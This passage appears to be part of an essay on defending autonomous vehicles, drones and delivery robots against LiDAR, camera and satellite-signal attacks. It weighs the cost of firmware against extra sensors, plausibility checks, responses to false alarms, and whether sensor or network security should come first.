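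The cheapest defence depends on how many machines share its cost. Suppose, using invented prices, that changing a LiDAR's pulse timing by firmware costs $2 million in engineering and testing, while an extra sensor costs $200 per vehicle. The two options cost the same at 10,000 vehicles. A robotaxi operator with 3,000 cars would pay $667 per car for the firmware, so the sensor is cheaper. A mass-market carmaker that sells a million cars would pay only $2 per car for the firmware, so it has a stronger reason to prefer software. A LiDAR manufacturer can spread the engineering cost further, over all its customers.

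Extra hardware has drawbacks besides its price. Petit and colleagues observe that additional cameras and better optics take up space and require more computing, which is a problem in a cost-sensitive industry. An optical filter takes up little room, but like a global shutter or a different image sensor, it is hard to add later. The threat model therefore has to be ready when designers choose the sensors, several years before the first car is sold.

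Firmware can be updated after the sale only while someone maintains it. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in May 2026 Germany asked the UN working party what should happen to vehicle safety when a manufacturer closes and can no longer meet its obligations. A published sensor attack may remain useful to attackers for as long as unpatched cars are on the road. Small robot companies are probably more likely than large carmakers to close while their products are still in use.

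Plausibility checks, which compare a reading with what is physically possible, are often the cheapest option. For example, if a LiDAR scans every 40 milliseconds and a car seems to jump 9 metres between two scans, the car would have to be moving at 225 metres per second, or 810 kilometres per hour. The software can reject that reading without an additional sensor. It can also check for shadows, since a solid wall should block the LiDAR's view of anything behind it. This check would have raised suspicion about the false walls in the 2015 experiment.

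Such checks need exceptions because a LiDAR can detect objects through glass and receive several echoes in rain, and a real pedestrian can step out from behind a van without any earlier detection. An attacker who knows the rules can also try to satisfy them by moving the false object smoothly, but this takes more skill than just making points appear. Removal attacks require a different check. When a LiDAR suddenly receives no echoes from one direction, even from the road surface, the software should treat that area as unknown rather than empty.

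### When caution becomes the weakness

Every check needs a rule for what the machine does when a reading fails it. Braking to a halt in traffic at every alarm could injure more people than the attacks would, because most alarms will be false. Suppose a check raises one false alarm every 10,000 miles. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's does, would have 400 false alarms a week. If real attacks occur less than once in 90 million miles, the rough limit inferred from Waymo's record, there would be at least 9,000 false alarms for each real attack.

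A smaller response does less harm when the alarm is false. If a car slows from 50 to 40 kilometres per hour, its braking distance falls from about 16 metres to 10, assuming it brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The car can then gather a few more frames and check its other sensors. It should stop only if the readings for the space it is about to enter remain doubtful, and it should leave the traffic lane first if it can still see well enough to do so.

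An attacker can exploit any of these responses if he learns what triggers them. According to AUTOCRYPT, the new UN rules require a vehicle that relies on a human backup to bring itself to a safe and controlled state if that person doesn't respond, which gives an attacker a fallback to target. Removing the fallback would be worse, so designers should make it less rewarding to trigger. When a delivery robot stops, it can keep its compartment locked, send its position and save the sensor data, so a thief who confuses it would still have to force the lock.

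Fleet operators also need to plan for many cars stopping at once. If each stopped car needs five minutes of a remote worker's time, ten workers can release 120 cars an hour. If someone stops 150 cars an hour, the queue grows by 30 every hour. If the cars resolve four in five doubtful situations themselves, only 30 an hour need help, and three workers are enough. No published experiment has disrupted traffic on this scale, but accidental causes, such as a badly placed reflective sign, could produce the same queue.

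Routing the fleet around a suspicious street protects the cars, but an attacker could then close that street to the whole fleet with a single lamp or laser. An operator can limit the disruption by reopening the street after a short time, sending one car without passengers to check, and asking a person to look for the source.

### Sensors or networks first

The argument for spending on network and software flaws first is that one attack can reach many vehicles. In 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep over the mobile phone network, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Even at 1,000 cars a day, a roadside attacker would need almost four years to reach that many. Someone who breaks into a fleet operator's computers might also be able to send commands to every connected car. In April 2026 the British government warned that an automated vehicle could receive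 unauthorised requests from an operator under attack (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026)). It pointed out that Regulation 155 covers risks from a manufacturer's suppliers but doesn't define how to manage risks from operators, who are the manufacturer's customers.

Supporters of this position can also point to the lack of confirmed attacks on vehicle sensors outside research. An engineer who spends a year defending against a hypothetical laser attack can't spend that year fixing a known flaw in the update system.

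Every threat model should include cheap sensor attacks, partly because adding them takes little work. Listing an attack, rating it and recording a decision might take a few days, and the decision can be to accept the risk. Regulation 155 already requires manufacturers to assess relevant risks, and the protection it requires need only be "proportionate". If a manufacturer leaves an attack out, nobody will reconsider it when someone publishes easier instructions or sells a finished device.

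Network security can't compensate for a weak sensor, and some sensor attacks scale, notably misleading signs, false satellite signals and malware in LiDAR firmware. Such malware is both a software attack and a sensor attack, so securing suppliers and updates also protects against it.

Much of the disagreement disappears when deciding which attacks to include in a threat model is separate from deciding how much to spend on defending against them. Cheap attacks belong in the threat model of any machine whose sensors strangers can reach. For a robotaxi or a connected car, network and software flaws should usually get more of the money, because one mistake there can endanger many people at once. The exception is sensor hardware, because waiting until after an attack to choose it may mean replacing parts in every car.

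Defences that also help in ordinary traffic should be among the first adopted, because they can be worthwhile even if no attack ever occurs. Companies reported 617 crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA between July 2021 and May 2024, according to Khan, Islam and Hasan, and there is no public sign that a sensor attack caused any of them. Random pulse timing also reduces interference between neighbouring LiDARs, and a camera that discards badly overexposed images may cope better with headlights.

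The order of priorities changes for a drone or delivery robot with few sensors. A $223 transmitter can send a drone off course if it depends on unsigned satellite signals, and a thief may only need to make a delivery robot treat one camera as unreliable. Designers should still secure the network, but they shouldn't wait until that work is finished to give the drone a second way to determine its position, or the robot a locked compartment and a sensible response to an unreliable camera.
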